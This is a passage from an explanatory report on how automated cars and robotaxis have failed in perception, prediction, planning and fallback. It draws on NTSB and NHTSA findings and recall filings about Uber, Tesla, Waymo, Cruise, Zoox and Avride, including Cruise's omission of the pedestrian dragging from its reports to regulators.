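According to Volvo's simulation, its forward collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, while the operator was still looking down. By switching off the factory system, Uber removed both this warning and a second automatic braking system.

### False alarms and misses

Uber suppressed braking because it feared false alarms. If a detector processes ten frames a second and reports a nonexistent obstacle in one frame out of 10,000, it produces 3.6 false alarms an hour. A car that braked hard for each one would eventually cause a rear-end collision. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. The NTSB doesn't attribute those collisions to needless braking, but they gave Uber reason to worry about it.

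Raising the confidence threshold removes false detections, but it also removes real obstacles that look faint. The system can instead wait for confirmation, but the car keeps moving while it waits. Requiring three matching frames instead of one adds 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at 45 mph. Uber's one-second delay used up 19 of the 22 metres the car had left before the collision.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the car responds. Slowing slightly for an uncertain object does little harm, so a car can do that on weak evidence and brake hard only on strong evidence. Uber's software had no such intermediate response for the object in the next lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it did not predict that the object would be in the car's path, and the car did not respond.

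Uber later dropped the suppression and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed a car stops in about a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph and has more time to confirm a detection, so the result is weak evidence that the same would hold on faster roads.

### Crossing trailers

Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, failed in a similar way in two fatal crashes in Florida. In Williston in May 2016, a Model S using Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was crossing the highway. In Delray Beach in March 2019, a Model 3 did the same. Neither car braked or warned its driver before impact, and both drivers died.

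The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system in the Williston car to identify a truck crossing its path. The side of a trailer is hard to detect by camera or radar. A pale trailer may have little contrast against a bright sky, and because radar measures speed only towards or away from the car, a crossing trailer registers as almost stationary, like a bridge or an overhead sign. Software that braked for every such echo would brake needlessly at bridges. In the Delray Beach crash, almost three years later, the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and Tesla had still not designed the emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic.

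Both cars were operating at Level 2. The NTSB blamed the truck drivers for failing to yield and the Tesla drivers for relying too heavily on the automation, a problem that also led to Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall. Trailers cross highways every day, but Tesla's collision-avoidance functions could not respond to one crossing the car's path.

### Why repeated looks help less than expected

A car approaching a trailer gets many chances to detect it. If a detector misses an object in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten frames in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion, so no fleet would ever encounter such a case.

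But misses are not independent. Most of what makes an object hard to detect, such as its shape, its colour or the light behind it, hardly changes in a second. Suppose that 99% of objects are ordinary, with a miss rate of 0.1% per frame, and that the other 1% are strange to the detector, with a miss rate of 90%. The average miss rate is still 1%. The chance of missing a random object ten times running is now about

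0.01 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0035,

or one in 290. Looking twenty times reduces it only to one in 820. Both detectors would get the same score in a test that counts single frames.

Even this model is optimistic, because it assumes that successive misses of the same unfamiliar object are independent. If the detector misses a particular trailer in every frame and at every distance, more frames won't help. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a requirement for a perception system has to limit long runs of misses on particular kinds of object, as well as the average error.

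Adding a second type of sensor helps more than taking extra frames from the first if the two have different weaknesses, but the benefit disappears if a later stage handles the combined data badly. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman, but the system fed both sets of data into the same flawed path prediction.

### Glare, fog and dust

Bad visibility can affect every camera frame while it lasts. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and the software it sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), another Level 2 system, now relies on cameras alone. To compensate, Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

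In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system performs in poor visibility. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, including one that killed a person in November 2023. Investigators also planned to examine six other recent incidents that might be related.

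In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect that visibility had deteriorated or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's own material revealed further similar crashes, and in each the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare or dust hid the vehicle from the software, which also failed to detect the poor visibility in time to warn the driver. Without that warning, the driver had no particular reason to take over.

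Tesla started work on an improved version of the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. The company estimates that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is the closest thing to a public measurement of the fix, but it comes from the manufacturer, which does not say the update would have prevented those crashes. There may also have been more than nine such crashes. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying them consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

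NHTSA has requested the figures that would show how robust the perception is. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver, and how many miles the cars have driven in each mode. With the detection distances, an engineer could repeat the Tempe calculation for a foggy road. The car is going too fast if its stopping distance is longer than the distance at which its cameras can detect an object in fog.

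NHTSA has also asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. In July the case was still an engineering analysis covering nine crashes. NHTSA aims to complete that stage in September 2027.

### Chains, gates and a hidden officer

Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but they have still hit things that a human driver would find obvious. In May 2025 the company recalled the software in 1,212 robotaxis because some had collided with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) covers 16 collisions, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had cited seven of them, the earliest from December 2022, and Waymo disclosed the other nine during the agency's investigation.

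A chain across a driveway is hard for lidar to detect. If a sensor's beams are separated by 0.2 degrees, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and much of a chain one centimetre thick can fall between two beams. A gate is large enough to detect, but it may be open on one visit and closed on the next, and from some angles it looks like the fence beside it. These are general difficulties, and it is not known which of them affected Waymo's cars. The company attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. That wording covers both perception and planning, and Waymo left the cause field in the report blank.

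Waymo had already installed the remedy by the time of the recall. It released new software on 7 November 2024 and finished updating the fleet on 26 December, and it says the update greatly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. The last of the sixteen collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout. The recall report doesn't specify whether that car had received the update, so the collision could be a failure of either the old software or the new.

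Another Waymo recall, filed on 19 November 2026, involved a person the car had recognised. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a robotaxi was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had completed a software update on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, and describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

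A 12-metre bus passing at 10 metres per second hides a person standing behind it for more than a second, which is at least 12 frames at ten frames a second. A tracker with a short memory would delete the officer's track in that time, and the instruction to stop might be lost with it. The tracker could also have kept the officer while the planner treated the signal as expired. Retraining the detector would not fix either fault, because the car had already recognised the officer and the signal. The car needed a rule that an order to stop remains in force until someone withdraws it, even while the person who gave it is out of sight.

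## Cars that predicted or planned wrongly

Most of the cars described below had detected the relevant object, as had the robotaxi that lost sight of a police officer, but then predicted its movement wrongly or chose an unsafe response to it. The evidence comes mainly from the companies' recall filings, which describe a fault in a paragraph or two, without the kind of second-by-second data that the NTSB published on the Tempe crash.

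### How a planner chooses

A planner generates many candidate paths, each with its own speeds, and scores every one. In a common design, the score is a sum of penalties, and the planner picks the path with the lowest total. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks in Interactive Highway Traffic* (2026) describes a planner for automated trucks that adds up seven terms, including penalties for straying from a reference speed, accelerating hard and leaving too small a gap to other vehicles. Five of the terms depend on the truck's own motion, and only the safety and collision terms depend on where the software predicts other vehicles will be.

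An invented example shows how much those predictions matter. A robotaxi is approaching a car waiting at the end of a driveway, and it can either keep its speed or slow down. The penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, multiplied by its probability. Slowing down adds a penalty of 5 points for delay and discomfort, but divides the probability of a collision by 20.

| Predicted chance of a collision at full speed | Cost of keeping speed | Cost of slowing | Choice |
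|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 5 + 0.1 = 5.1 | Keep speed |
| 2% | 20 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Slow down |

The waiting car, its distance and the penalties are the same in both rows, but the changed prediction reverses the choice. The choice switches where 1,000p = 5 + 50p, at a probability p of about 0.53%. If engineers doubled the penalty for slowing, this threshold would rise to about 1.05%, and a robotaxi facing a 1% risk would keep its speed even with a perfect prediction. A wrong prediction could produce the same behaviour, so video alone can't show whether the prediction or the penalty was wrong.

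If a planner simply adds up penalties, saving enough time can also outweigh a small risk to someone's life. The planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) limits this by splitting the penalty for risk into two parts. A language model can adjust the first part to suit the scene or a request. The second is a very large, fixed penalty that applies whenever the probability of a collision exceeds a chosen threshold. That probability is still a prediction, so the fixed penalty won't apply if the estimate is wrongly below the threshold.

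Designers can also rank goals instead of adding them up. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method behind the self-driving cars of the developer nuTonomy. Each rule measures how badly a path violates it. If the rules form a single ranked list, a lower rule matters only when paths tie on every rule above it. With the collision rule above the lane rule, a car that can't stop for an obstacle will cross a double solid line to miss it. If the designers also rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause, the car will stay in its lane and hit the obstacle when there is an oncoming vehicle in the other lane. A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked, which gives the planner useful freedom when either choice is safe, but the designers have to know which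 pairs of rules those are.

Both methods can include learning. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some less critical rules and priorities from data while keeping the safety rules at the top. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026), training adjusts the penalty weights based on the error in the final plan. So a company that attributes a crash to "planning" has not revealed whether a person or a training run set the priorities or weights.

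Engineers often score a prediction model by the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of people or vehicles. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that a lower average error doesn't necessarily lead to better planning. Success rates rose when training substantially improved the match between the model's stated uncertainty and its actual errors, though routes became moderately longer and slower. Small improvements made no noticeable difference. In the driveway example, the planner needs events given a 0.2% probability to happen about two times in a thousand.

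### The hidden half of a bus

On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, but the bus was slowing down. The car braked too late and, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, hit the bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt.

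Cruise attributed the crash to a prediction error and traced the error to software released on 12 January. It updated all 300 vehicles within two days. Its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind, and its simulations suggested that even very similar encounters would rarely lead to a collision.

The rear of the bus was visible throughout, so comparing its predicted and measured positions might have caught the error. If a bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared while the software expects constant speed, its rear is 1 metre closer than predicted after one second and 4 metres closer after two. Cruise's software needed a rule that the car's measurements override its inferences about anything hidden. The software could still keep a police officer's order in memory while a bus blocks the view, because nothing visible would contradict it.

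Cruise does not say in either account whether the faulty part was learned. The description of two connected sections, one following the other, reads like an explicit model of how such vehicles bend, which engineers could have written by hand, but a trained predictor could also have learned the pattern from examples.

### Two collisions with the same pickup

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both Waymo cars were empty and hit the pickup at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

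In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo blames an incorrect prediction of the towed pickup's motion, which implies that the cars had detected the pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Waymo doesn't say whether the predictor was trained or which movement it predicted. It may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck, or that it would drive off in the direction it was facing.

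Waymo calls such a configuration exceptionally rare, and it probably is, but rarity per mile understates the risk to a fleet. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas a human driver may well get past an oddly towed pickup that another driver misjudged. Once such a vehicle is on the road, every robotaxi that comes up behind it is therefore at risk until somebody intervenes. Waymo updated its 444 cars between 20 December and 12 January, and filed the recall in February after several discussions with NHTSA.

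### Conflicts that never came

Braking to avoid a predicted collision can expose a car to a different one. On 3 June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic when a vehicle approached at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. According to Cruise's explanation in NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and an emergency feature, the reflexive planner, braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The other vehicle went straight and struck the stopped Cruise car near its right rear wheel.

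The police put most of the fault on the other driver, and Cruise argued that its car had taken the smaller of two risks. This was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of that type. But Cruise found that with the updated software it released in July, the car would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. Stopping in the middle of an intersection is safe only if the other driver does what the software predicts.

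Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar failure in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a fault that appears when a car creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. Above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming, plan a path based on that prediction and have no time to correct the path. Zoox temporarily kept its driverless cars off faster roads and updated the software within ten days.

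Confidence in the prediction matters here because braking is tolerable whether the other car pulls out or stops, while steering around its expected position may work for only one of those outcomes. If the predicted probability that the car will pull out is 99%, the planner may steer, but at 60% it has more reason to brake. Zoox's filing doesn't specify which path the robotaxi chose, or whether the predictor was trained.

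### School buses and the duty not to block them

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking what the company calls priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Making room for a city bus is usually good driving, but these features, after being present for some time, caused the fault that Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

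In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped or was about to stop for a school bus could wrongly infer that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The car had recognised the bus, since it was already yielding to it, but its prediction was wrong and its planner ranked clearing the way above staying stopped.

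| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm is in |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and identify the fault |
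| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an update outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update across the fleet |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo reported no collisions. NHTSA opened its investigation after an event in Atlanta on 22 September. By the agency's account, a car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered round the front and drove off along the left side, passing near students who were getting off. Waymo's first known event has the same date, but in that event the car slowed without stopping, and the filing doesn't include the city.

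The 12 citations are a minimum, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, though some of those may have had other causes. NHTSA estimated that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, which makes about 14 million miles between mid-September and the start of the update. But calculating a failure rate requires the number of encounters with stopped school buses, which Waymo doesn't give.

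The planner's ranking was probably wrong before August too. With the old prediction method, the software apparently did not determine that a car was blocking a stopped school bus, so the ranking had no effect. A test of the new predictor alone could have shown better average accuracy and still missed the problem, which appeared only when the predictor's output reached an older feature that engineers had no obvious reason to retest.

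Waymo says that, after its update, avoiding blocking another vehicle no longer outranks staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Changing this priority is sensible because the predictor will sometimes be wrong again, and its errors shouldn't override a legal duty to stop. But in November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it was examining happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

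Between August and December 2025, Zoox identified 62 cases in which its cars had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists among the causes mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and badly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. The lane crossings therefore had causes in perception, routing and planning. An update in November addressed only some of the cases, and Zoox released a second in December. It reported no collisions.

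### A pole that counted for little

Planners also take into account how bad a collision would be. Braking hard for every plastic bag would be dangerous, so it makes sense to give light debris a low penalty. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for the car to hit the pole. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path. Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

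The filing doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. In the driveway example, the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points. If a low damage score cut that to 2, the penalty for even a certain collision would be smaller than the 5 points for slowing, and the planner would drive into the object. The error was in the perception system's estimate of severity, which the planner then used. The car had already detected the pole and didn't need to predict its movement.

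Waymo blamed the combination of software and map, and corrected both in all 672 vehicles. The map correction adds a hard edge around poles, so the car should avoid them even if the score is wrong again, but it doesn't protect against poles missing from the map. Waymo doesn't say whether the score came from a network trained on images or a hand-written table of object types.

### Slowing for a flood

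On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road in San Antonio with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the flood carried the car into Salado Creek. The car's perception had worked at least well enough to detect the possible hazard. Waymo does not mention prediction in the filing and describes the defect as a wrong response, in which the car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads.

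Slowing for a doubtful detection gives the car more time to examine it, but the car still has to stop at the water's edge if the doubt remains. Although lower speed reduces the harm from hitting most obstacles, deep moving water can carry off a car that enters it at walking pace, so a penalty that shrinks as the car slows would be wrong for a flood.

The filing doesn't explain why the car responded differently on faster roads. The planner may have put a high penalty on stopping in a fast lane, where a following driver might not expect it. Waymo also doesn't specify how far ahead the car detected the water, or whether a trained component chose the response.

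The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive in weather that might flood higher-speed roads. It applied this interim remedy to all 3,791 vehicles through weather controls and map changes. The restriction narrows the ODD but doesn't change how a car responds to water, so a car that met an unexpected flood would presumably still slow down and drive in. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (May 2026) listed the final remedy as under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo told TTNews that it was working on additional software safeguards.

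### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's next recall combined two faults. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that all six cars failed to recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place to improve its cars' awareness of closures.

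Then, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes these entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the zone. This leaves the cause unclear, and the two faults need different fixes. The software needs better perception if it didn't recognise the zone, and a different ranking of dangers if it recognised the zone but entered to avoid something else. For example, it will select an empty lane behind cones if the penalty for crossing the cones is smaller than the penalty for staying near a slow lorry. Waymo doesn't identify the other hazards, describe what the cars predicted or reveal which parts of the software were trained.

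Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, only outlined the remedy. The amended version of 2 July describes software that recognises construction zones better and ranks them above other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a zone, which should reduce the danger whichever fault led the car there. Waymo also added more remote assistance and operational measures for planned closures.

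Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June. The company filed another recall over closed freeway lanes in November.

### Trained or written by hand?

None of these filings shows whether the faulty part was trained. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it empty or marked it "not reported" in all five of its filings described here, and Cruise did the same in its filing on the bus collision. The useful explanations are in the descriptions of the defect and the remedy.

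Waymo published a description of its trained prediction and planning models in December 2025, the month of the school bus recall, so the prediction method that changed in August was probably trained. The older feature for priority vehicles could be a hand-written rule, a trained preference or a mixture. The description is weaker evidence for the pickup and the pole, because Waymo may have rebuilt much of the software between those incidents and December 2025.

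In the school bus events, a separate layer was supposed to check each path before the car followed it. At least a dozen times, the car still drove past a school bus that was signalling it to stop. Waymo hasn't explained whether the layer did not check for that rule or relied on the same mistaken conclusion that the car had to clear the way. Engineers could add a missing rule, but if the layer relied on the same conclusion, it was not an independent check in this case.

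### Avride's lane changes

Avride tests automated cars in Texas and carries passengers in Dallas through Uber. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of 16 crashes involving Avride's cars, including one that allegedly caused a minor injury. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), investigators saw videos in which the cars changed lanes into neighbouring vehicles, failed to slow for slow or stopped vehicles ahead, failed to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked it. NHTSA wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness" and insufficient competence.

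Assertive drivers often move into small gaps, expecting the driver behind to make room. A car that never did this might wait a long time to merge in dense traffic. But a planner becomes too assertive if it overestimates how often others will yield or penalizes small gaps too little. NHTSA's *Report 31101-13624* describes a car in Dallas that was moving into the lane to its right at 7 mph in December 2025 when it collided with a heavy truck going straight in that lane. In NHTSA's *Report 31101-14150*, from February 2026, a car in slow traffic began to move left while a pickup was alongside and mostly past it. The reports don't establish whether the cars had detected the other vehicles, misjudged their speed or expected them to yield.

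In August 2026 Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. Its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) says only that the system may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The fault could be a badly calibrated score in a trained model or a bad threshold in a hand-written rule, and it could lie in perception, prediction or planning. The remedy limits sideways movement, restricts the lanes a car may move into and blocks a lane change when the software identifies a possible conflict. These limits should help whatever the cause, if the software detects the other vehicle. The recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, so it doesn't account for the crashes into stopped vehicles and objects ahead.

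The records are also inconsistent. According to Avride's filing, NHTSA cited 21 incidents, but NHTSA's summary reports 16 crashes. Avride released three corrective updates between January and March 2026 and finished installing them on 27 April, before the investigation opened. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026) lists as defective only the versions that preceded the first update, but the collision with the pickup happened in February, after that update's release. The car may not have received the January update, or the later updates may also have been necessary.

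An operator was in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes. Avride concedes that the sideways manoeuvres could begin with little warning and leave the operator too little time to prevent a collision. A car moving sideways at 1 metre per second closes a one-metre gap in one second, about as long as the operator in Tempe had between looking up and the impact. Avride's latest update, which it had installed in 60% of its fleet by 8 August, adds a collision warning for the operator.

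## Fallback: stopping, remote help and human takeover

Avride kept an operator behind the wheel in case its software failed. A driverless robotaxi has to stop or contact remote staff for help, while a driver-assistance system relies on the person in the driver's seat. Stopping is safe only if the car does less harm stopped than moving. Remote help has to arrive quickly and be correct, and drivers can take over in time only if they are already watching the road.

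### Where a car stops

Cruise ranked faults in its cars by how much driving ability they left, and each serious rank called for a different kind of stop. The ranking appears in the report on its worst crash that Cruise (2024) released, written by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. After a fault that put its driving ability at risk, the car would pull over somewhere safe at the roadside. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it would slow gradually while steering away from intersections and other high-risk places. If it had lost the whole system, it would stop quickly in its lane.

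Different kinds of stop can count as a minimal risk condition, including a stop in a traffic lane. The worse a car's fault, the less choice it has of where to stop, so it may have to stop in its lane even if that blocks the only route to a fire. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) warns against taking the term literally, because the risk that remains after the stop need not be the lowest available.

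### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane and was standing in the Nissan's, blocked by oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's data.

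| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | Software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian could meet |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | Robotaxi commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
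| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph; software infers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a second stop |
| 8.8 | Robotaxi comes to rest |

The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a trained model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that Californian law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The software checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other.

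Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could still have avoided her if it had commanded the brakes when she landed in its lane, but it did so about half a second later. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. That matters for blame, but it is a low standard here because, as Koopman observes, companies commonly argue that their cars will be safer than human drivers, with better sensors and faster reactions.

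A worse error came after the robotaxi had stopped. The software inferred the point of impact from the positions of tracked objects just before the collision. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, leaving in view only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane.

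The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so after standing still for a twentieth of a second it moved off to find a better place to stop. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one wheel was no longer turning at the same speed as the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

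Cruise's software treated any object it hit as a possible pedestrian unless it was a vehicle or something similarly large, so a better pedestrian classifier would not have been enough to prevent the dragging. The car's response depended on where the pedestrian was, which the tracker got wrong. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault. The design was weak because it let the car drive on after hitting a possible pedestrian, based on one inference about the point of impact.

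Koopman recommends that, after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, and should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that the remote assistants did. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking San Francisco's streets may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the lane so quickly.

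Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said that its updated software would have kept the car stationary.

### What Cruise left out of its reports

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise's staff tried to play a video of the dragging but did not mention it themselves. According to Quinn Emanuel, internet problems probably kept both agencies from seeing the video clearly. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy the same day, but left the dragging out of both its written crash report and the follow-up report due after ten days. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

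Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, but its lawyers had interviewed Cruise's employees and contractors and none of the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. An engineer who read only the first two written reports would have learned that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, but would have had no reason to examine what the robotaxi did after it stopped.

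### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But when its software had low confidence, a car could request confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in these requests and a backlog that left cars standing in already congested streets.

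*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the figures that Waymo later disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without having to be retrieved. The county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, probably because it counted each stop as a separate car.

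Most of a fleet can stop if its cars ask questions faster than remote assistants can answer them. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants and each question takes a minute to answer, so the assistants can answer 20 a minute. If each car asks once per hour of driving, the assistants receive about 13 questions a minute and keep up. If each car asks every ten minutes of driving, the queue grows until about 600 cars are standing still and the other 200 ask only 20 questions a minute.

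| Driving time between questions | Assistants | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 20 | Few | A minute or so |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |

In the second row, 20 cars a minute get an answer and each then drives for ten minutes, so only 200 are moving at any time. Doubling the staff would still leave half the fleet stationary. Enough assistants for a normal day can therefore be far too few in a power cut, because the cars run the same software and have the same problem at the same time. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

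Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An assistant who helps one car at a time may release a car that is still blocked, so somebody has to choose the order in which cars are helped. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't send a request for help.

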